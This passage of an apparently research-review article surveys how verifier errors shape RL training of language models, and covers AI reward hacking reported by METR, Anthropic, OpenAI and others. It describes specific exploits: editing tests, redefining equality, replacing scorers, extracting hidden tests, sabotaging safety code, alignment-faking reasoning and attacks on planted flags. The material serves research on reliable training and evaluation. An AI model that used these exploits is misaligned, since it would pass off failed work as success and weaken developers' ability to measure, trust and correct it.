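The equation for the larger model also predicts that training with a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers gives accuracy several points higher than training with a perfect one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about this optimum because they ran each setting only once. The same equation predicts a similar gain from rejecting about 27% of correct answers, which contradicts their claim that false rejections steadily reduce accuracy. Both predicted gains may come from fitting a simple curve to accuracy that falls steeply when both error rates are high.

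Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare the two errors, but their design could not separate their effects. For each group, one random draw determined whether the verifier rejected all correct outputs, and another determined whether it accepted all wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every output got the same reward and GRPO got no signal about correctness. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of learning signals unchanged.

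### Errors with a trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted verifier errors that depend on what the output contains. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four outputs per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

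They describe three ways a run can fall short of clean training. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind that of clean training but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. In a *collapse*, it falls. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
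| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use the LaTeX marker `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" understates the effect in some of these runs. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected.

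Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its output. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy can avoid rejection only if it has another way to express a correct answer, so it gets no useful signal on a topic where the verifier rejects every answer.

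The tolerance for near misses caused a plateau for a different reason. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every output then got the same reward, and learning stalled because GRPO relies on differences in reward between outputs.

Egashira and colleagues next accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier makes strictly fewer errors than one that accepts near misses on both sides, but training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. A developer who chose the verifier with the lower error rate would therefore have picked the worse one. The one-sided reward probably trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

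The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. But tolerance for near misses did more damage. Its accuracy collapsed at every threshold tested except one part in 10,000, where it levelled off. The cascade that Xin audited uses the same tolerance, but when adding long decimals, a wrong answer can easily be this close to the right one.

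The main pattern held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It weakened when the trigger worked only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% neither model learned to exploit the word.

### Why "python" and "Certainly" had different effects

When "Certainly" was the rewarded word, the model opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Rewarding "python" reinforced a way of answering that led to wrong results, in which the model wrote code that it could not run and then made up a result. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

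Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and *A\** is the advantage each output would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Then *C* is +1 if the trigger appears only in the correct outputs, −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

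They then used three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs before training. Four examples show how the initial frequency and the conditional advantage interact:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
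| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers until every output earned the reward, and accuracy levelled off. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both had a negative conditional advantage. "Reason step by" was common and tended to accompany wrong answers, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as correct answers took over. This fits the calculation by Moya and colleagues, in which the more common of two rewarded behaviours displaces the other.

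Conditional advantage explains the outcomes well, but it is hard to use as a warning because calculating it requires knowing the trigger and having correct verdicts for a sample of outputs. A developer who already knew that "python" earned a reward could fix the verifier without calculating it.

### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A developer may have a reliable verifier that takes too many resources to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using one occasionally would help. For the errors that caused a plateau, using the correct verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using the correct verifier every second step.

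In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and produced no learning signal, so the policy learned almost entirely from the steps with the correct verifier. A developer could therefore see a high false-acceptance rate on the faulty steps while the policy was improving.

### When the policy can change the test

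*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault in the environment, whereas the errors so far were in how the verifier judged an output. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. It earned the reward if the test passed after any edits, while the researchers separately checked its answer against the original puzzle.

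Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit this and the other six improved at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that had passed by tampering. The fine-tuned models still almost never tampered at first, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to tamper without this fine-tuning, ended up tampering in 96% of its outputs, and its accuracy on the real puzzle fell. Llama-3.1-8B's tampering rate stayed near zero.

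To check the cause, Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles. The verifier had the same flaw in both runs, so a few fine-tuning examples determined whether the model exploited it. An audit of the model's outputs just before reinforcement learning would have found almost no false acceptances in either run.

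The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, where the model could see some of the tests, a language-model judge classed 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3%. The judge's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The models cheated differently on these tasks, by copying expected results from the visible tests into their programs.

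Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies during training. Instructions not to touch the test reduced tampering, but the stricter wording also reduced real accuracy to zero. Giving tampered solutions a smaller reward worked better, and it didn't require a perfect verifier because any tampering visibly changed the files. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same environment and again found that training on the test result alone quickly led to tampering. Adding a learned reward for resembling human-chosen demonstrations nearly eliminated the tampering, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained it.

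### From planted errors to real ones

These experiments show that particular errors can cause a plateau or a collapse, but not how often real verifiers contain such errors. The planted triggers may also exaggerate the danger, because the word "Certainly" earned a reward on every question, whereas a missing unit test usually affects only one task.

They may also understate it, because a real verifier can have several faults that interact. Egashira and colleagues combined two errors, rewarding the word "Certainly" and rejecting answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, and its progress was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although it had only levelled off with the "Certainly" error alone.

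Plesner and colleagues made the errors more realistic by replacing the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with clean training, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the real score then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. The researchers could not isolate the cause because they ran each judge only once and measured its accuracy on a different policy's outputs.

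*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the errors an existing test suite already makes instead of planting new ones. It measures the suite's false acceptances on each task, then checks how they affect training.

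## Training experiments with the errors verifiers already have

Several experiments leave a verifier's own errors in place and compare the outcome with training on a better verifier.

### Three tests or a hundred

Rajan's audit found wrong repairs that pass their tests, but it did not show what a policy learns from such tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July 2026, Chuyifei Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short Python problems from MBPP with two different test suites. In five runs, a program earned the reward by passing the task's original tests, about 3 on average. In the other five, it had to pass the extra tests from EvalPlus instead, about 105 per task. All ten runs used GRPO for 400 steps.

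Zhang then used the extra tests to score the models on 292 held-out tasks from MBPP and HumanEval. Before the runs began, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the threshold for judging it. Training on the original tests would count as no worse on average if it reduced held-out accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but their held-out accuracy was only 0.20 points lower. Allowing for variation between runs, the loss was at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence, well within the threshold. But training added only about two points to held-out accuracy with either test suite, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

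Across the five runs, the original tests accepted 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, about 9% of the programs the policy wrote. Zhang classified each one under written rules and found that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were faulty. Some rejected correct code, some used inputs the task did not allow, and some required one of several reasonable conventions. Zhang's first estimate was 68.84%, and it fell as the audit found more of these faults. Repeating the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size gave 45.37% and 62.78%, though the audit of the Llama programs was less thorough.

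The extra tests remove false acceptances but add false rejections, so the experiment compared two faulty verifiers. Part of the 8.37 points is reward that the extra tests wrongly withheld. The extra tests also produced the held-out scores, which probably favors the models trained with those tests. The small gap in held-out scores is therefore stronger evidence that the original tests did little harm.

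### Predicting where the tests will fail

Zhang could predict which tasks would have the most false acceptances. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang took the ones that passed the original tests and measured what share failed the extra tests. Ranking the tasks by this share gave a similar order to ranking them by false acceptances during training, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical order). On the 77 tasks that this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model.

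The check needs only 4,000 programs, and repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false acceptances. But the check requires a second test suite that is better than the first. It can also miss a weak suite if the untrained model rarely passes the task. One task with no false acceptances in the check had only one passing program.

The prediction worked partly because the policy's mistakes, which the untrained models already made, hardly changed. False acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false acceptance, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests, but such groups did not become more common. Zhang concludes that training on the original tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but did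 not teach the model to exploit the tests.

This conclusion is based on very little training. The published counts imply that the policy generated 16 programs per step, or 6,400 per run, which is about 26 per task in roughly three GRPO groups. Zhang also ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no increase in false acceptances, but for the Llama model the test would have missed a four-point rise over the run about 63% of the time. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were short.

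Stronger models could recognize many of the wrong programs just by reading the code. Given one wrong and one correct program that had both passed the original tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct one higher about 90% of the time, but only 62% of the time when it had written the programs itself. This suggests that model reviewers are less reliable when the policy is as capable as they are. It does not show that the model favors its own work, because the two sets of programs differ in other ways.

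### Better tests for larger models

*Themis*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Ye, Liu and colleagues, trained 7-billion-parameter models on test suites of different quality. For each problem, their system prompts a language model to write one program that generates test inputs and another that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 57.2% on three coding benchmarks. Training it on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, lowered the average to 56.7%. The reward quickly approached 1, so most groups had equal rewards and provided almost no training signal. Ye and colleagues attribute the high reward to false acceptances, but they do not report how many of the accepted programs were wrong, and the reward would also approach 1 if the problems were too easy.

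Selecting harder problems with more tests raised the score to 57.7%, and replacing the tests on those problems with new ones from Themis raised it to 58.8%. Only the last step changed the tests alone, so better tests account for 1.1 points. Ye and colleagues also replaced the tests in TACO, a dataset of programming-contest problems. All four models they trained did better with the new tests, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. For one model, the paper's averages imply a gain of 4.0 points, but the benchmark scores in the same table imply 1.2.

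Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs. In Zhang's experiment, two runs could differ by about a point by chance, so the individual gains are uncertain. But they are all in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Correct answers that earn nothing

In mathematics, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, on a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to more than 250,000 problems, with four responses per problem. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then judged these responses, and both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the two models on one.

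These figures also give a rough false-rejection rate. The model wrote about a million responses. If the checker accepted most of the rest, it rejected roughly one in ten correct answers, which is consistent with the 7% to 14% in Huang and colleagues' audit. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer. In one case, the checker rejected "odd" because the answer key was "Any odd number of participants".

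Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no answer to about 50% of the problems, while the language-model verifiers accepted none to only 35%. For the 15% in between, the policy had solved the problem but GRPO received no signal. By the end, about half of the problems had produced at least one false rejection. They suggest this was because the policy was trying out new answer formats, but the figure is cumulative, so it would rise even if the checker's error rate stayed constant.

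The proposed remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks every answer the rule-based verifier rejects. It adds 6% overhead to training. With TinyV, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of this gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. They also chose training problems on which the rules had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary dataset. However, their scoring could understate the gain on the other three benchmarks. They used Prime Verifier for these, and a model trained on TinyV's verdicts could lose credit for correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects.

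### A second opinion that the policy can fool

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of verifier, first on fixed answers and then in training. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But they rejected a larger share of correct answers as questions grew more varied, and Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers to general science questions.

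One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone and with a hybrid that passed the answers Math-Verify rejected to a small language model. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with Math-Verify and 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. The gap did not close as training continued. Math-Verify's false rejections are systematic, so longer training does not help on questions where it rejects every reasonable answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared rule-based and model-based verifiers in training, and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

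Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small language model to judge answers more accurately. The fine-tuned verifier did better on their labeled examples, but after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The same happened on a second mathematics dataset and on science questions. In the science experiment, the trained policy's best score was 35.9%, below the untrained model's 36.4%.

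Testing the verifier on prepared attacks would not have predicted this. Fine-tuning had roughly halved the share of gibberish answers it accepted, from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the policy's two main exploits. The policy trained with the original verifier never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that policy was too weak to find it, but they trained with the original verifier on only one dataset, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

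A third verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most about 1% of each main type of attack. In one training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### Lists instead of rules

A verifier with no learned parts can be just as easy to exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which some trains travel east and others west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives every train the right direction, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains passes even though it contains no rule.

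Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train has that name now. They also used this check, a form of metamorphic testing, as a reward. They trained Olmo-3-7B twice, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. The score before renaming then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When answers had to pass after renaming to earn the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

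Renaming closes only this loophole. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of features and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting rule would still pass after renaming, even though it doesn't capture the pattern.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano gave a list or a disguised list on 184 of the 250 hardest, GPT-5 mini on 59 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 on 1. The models they believe had no RLVR training never did this, so they conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. But such training does not always produce it. Olmo-3 32B never gave a list, while Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, did so 13 times. The training method of the OpenAI models is presumed, so the pair of Olmo-3-7B runs is much better evidence of what causes the behavior.

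### Why the outcomes differ

| Study | Error in the verifier | Can one trick work on most tasks? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Accepts some wrong programs | No sign of one | Inflated reward, little or no loss of accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | Tests miss wrong programs | Not reported | Accuracy 1 to 2 points lower than with better tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Rejects answers in unusual forms | Not applicable | Lower scores, mainly on answers that are hard to check |
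| Huang and colleagues, rules | Rejects answers in unusual forms | Not applicable | Accuracy 2.3 points lower than with the hybrid |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned model | Accepts "{" and gibberish | Yes | Collapse |
| Helff and colleagues | Accepts lists of labels | Yes | Reward rises while rule-finding stalls |

The third column seems to explain most of the pattern. A policy can output "{" on every question, and each time it passes, the policy becomes more likely to output it again. A list of labels is also useful on every puzzle. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment shared no such trick. On the task with the most genuinely wrong programs, all 55 were different. A mistake that passes one task's tests usually earns nothing on another, so the policy has little to generalise from.

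The policy also has to produce the trick, and whether it does depends on its ability and on how easily it can earn the reward without the trick. A model that has found a working rule doesn't need a list, and in Helff and colleagues' tests, lists were rare on easy puzzles and common on hard ones.

Training lengths are hard to compare by number of steps because Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 responses in each step, more than Zhang's policy wrote in a whole run of 400 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million responses by the time it began to exploit the verifier. Zhang's results therefore don't rule out that a policy would find a common weakness in MBPP's tests after a million attempts.

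The studies also measured different things. The reward in Zhang's experiment was clearly too high, but accuracy on new tasks hardly changed. Helff and colleagues tracked the policy's answers to their own puzzles and did not report whether it became worse at anything else. Xu and colleagues' result depends heavily on whether the average includes their own benchmark. Developers can check whether the reward can be trusted by comparing it with a better verifier on the training tasks, but they need held-out tasks to find out what the policy has learned.

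### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than how often they occur. They say that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, and they put Zhang's result in this group.

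This explains why some studies seem to contradict each other. Those that found an imperfect verifier "good enough" flipped verdicts at random, whereas those that found noisy data destructive used wrong answers the model itself tended to give. The same explanation fits the planted-error experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which a verifier with fewer errors led to worse training than one with more.

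The error rate still matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they affected 10% of questions, and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them. Random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that, within each kind of error, the rate determines how much accuracy is lost.

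A more serious difficulty with using the claim to make predictions is that it is partly true by definition. Exploitable errors do more damage, but an error counts as exploitable only if training can reinforce it. A developer needs to know before training starts whether an error is exploitable, and this is often unclear. Zhang's false acceptances count as unexploitable because they did not become more common. Results can also differ between runs with the same verifier and policy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained ten times with a language-model judge collapsed in five of the runs, mostly by learning to give empty answers.

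The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics problems, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results come from a single run. Xu et al., Huang et al. and Ye et al. trained only Qwen models, but Zhang also used DeepSeek and Llama, and Helff et al. used Olmo.

The reliance on Qwen matters because these models can improve even when the reward is meaningless. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Experiments on such a model may make a bad verifier look less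 harmful than it is.

Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on verifier errors in long agentic tasks, such as repairing a large codebase. Their evidence for those tasks comes from audits of the verifiers.

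## Test gaming observed by AI laboratories and outside evaluators

For long programming tasks, the closest substitute for a training experiment is developers' and outside evaluators' observations of large models. They report that some models write code to satisfy particular tests, and that some interfere with the program that scores them. Many developers and evaluators call both behaviours *reward hacking*, even in an evaluation, where the model receives no reward. A model that games an evaluation may have learned to do so while training on similar tasks, but the evaluation alone does not establish this.

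### Honest errors and exploits

Suppose a model misreads the largest-number task and writes a program that returns the last element. This is an honest error, but the program passes the three original tests, so the verifier accepts it. The verifier would also accept an exploit, such as a program that finds the expected values in memory and returns them.

These failures need different repairs. Better tests catch honest mistakes and, if they are hidden, also catch hard-coded answers. But a program that can replace the function that compares results will pass any added test, so the developer also has to isolate the checker by keeping the expected values and the scoring code where the model's program cannot read or change them. SWE-bench does part of this by applying the developers' test files after the model has finished, but the model's code still runs alongside the tests.

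*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily hard-code answers to the tests or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: held-out tests, a language-model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. Honest mistakes and exploits can both fail held-out tests, so a failure does not show which occurred. A check for edits is more specific, but it misses programs that hard-code the answers without editing the test files.

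### What METR saw in o3

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the scorer with one that always gave full marks. Adding test cases would not have stopped any of these exploits.

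The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, METR found it in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But those tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked through different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing a model its scorer.

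METR also searched for cheating differently on each benchmark. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run of the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Many HCAST tasks are pass-or-fail, so a high score doesn't reveal cheating. There, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, it found five cases in total, three by searching for high scores and four by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore warns that its counts may be far too low.

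Some cases were hard to classify. In a task about programming contests, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, although the code had no answers to read.

There is fairly good evidence that o3 could recognise its own exploits. METR showed it the plan for the graphics-chip task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. These answers came afterwards, so they don't prove that o3 was aware of the conflict when it wrote the code.

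Changing the prompt did not do much to stop o3 from planning exploits. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to the figures reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned an exploit in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. This difference is too small to show that the instruction backfired. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

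Human experts who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### What a model learns besides the exploit

METR tested finished models, so it could not observe how they learned to cheat. Researchers at Anthropic studied that directly. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, proceeded in three steps:

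1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about several ways to game tests, either by further training on synthetic documents or through the prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because those exploits worked there.
3. They tested it for misconduct that the training had not rewarded.

The exploits included ending the test run early with a success signal, returning an object that compares as equal to everything, and altering the reported test results. All of them attack the checking environment, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for, so these cases were much easier to identify than METR's.

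The model learned to use the exploits, and its scores for other misconduct rose sharply at about the same point in training. When assigned to work on a safety-research project's code, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors.

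Khalifa and colleagues had already seen cheating carry over from a number puzzle to other programming tasks. Here the learned behaviour spread further, to conduct unrelated to passing tests. An exploitable verifier may therefore do more damage than the lost accuracy that most training experiments measure.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to reduce the model's wider misconduct. Preventing the model from gaming the tests also prevented the wider misconduct, which is good evidence that the gaming led to it. Safety training on a broad range of situations also helped. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved the model's behaviour in chats, but misconduct remained in agentic tasks. In the third method, *inoculation prompting*, the researchers told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. This reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though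 the model exploited the tests in more than 99% of attempts.

They favour the explanation that the prompt changes what the behaviour implies. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to break rules in general, but the behaviour breaks no rule when the prompt permits it. Inoculation does not fix the verifier, which still rewards programs that do not solve the task, so the reward remains as poor a measure of correctness as before.

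The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers told the model about the exploits and chose environments where those exploits would work. In ordinary training, a model has to discover exploits itself, and developers fix many of the environments where they notice one.

### Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

One way to separate exploits from honest errors is to set a task with no legitimate solution. An honest attempt then has to fail, so a pass is strong evidence of gaming. Anthropic used such tasks for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), gives these rates:

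| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, and the instruction reduced its cheating in both settings. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer use. These rates are for tasks where cheating is the only way to succeed, and the same models would presumably cheat much less on tasks they can solve.

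OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related approach. OpenAI selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software. This second flag was outside the task but easier to reach. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

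OpenAI built this test after a July 2026 security incident that involved Hugging Face and arose from similar problems. OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating on other tasks but had not trained it on planted flags, so the result is some evidence that the training against cheating generalised. But Astra's written reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, and this suspicion may have made it behave better than it otherwise would.

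The same system card includes a less favourable result from the UK AI Security Institute, which simulated difficult security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A rate of zero on one planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has other opportunities to misbehave.

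### When the model can question the verifier

Hidden tests no longer protect a verifier once a model can discover what they contain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests' contents, and in another case extracted hidden source code.

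GPT-5.6's cheating made its ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. A training run that rewarded the same submissions would have counted the cheating as success.

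Isolation therefore has to limit what the checker returns as well as what the model can open. A developer can limit the number of submissions, return less detail about failures, or score the final program on tests that were not used on earlier submissions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks need to be secure by design. It groups past incidents into eight recurring flaws and uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them, which is fuzzing applied to the whole environment. METR similarly suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, because punishing the model for each detected exploit may teach it to choose ones that are harder to detect.

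### Comparing the rates

System cards often compare a new model with its predecessor, but the measure they use can change from one card to the next. OpenAI replays its staff's past coding tasks with a new model and has another model flag misconduct. One category, much broader than test gaming, covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval.

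In the September card for Astra, OpenAI reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks (0.135%), so Astra's rate was about half of Sol's. Transformer reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 card gave Sol a rate of 0.251%, which would make the fall look like three quarters. That rate is not directly comparable with Astra's because the sample of tasks had since changed and OpenAI had raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

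That fall is too large to be chance, but some of it could be misconduct that the monitor missed. The monitor judges misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra also expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when tasks where either model expressed this awareness were excluded, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though this check would miss awareness that a model didn't express.

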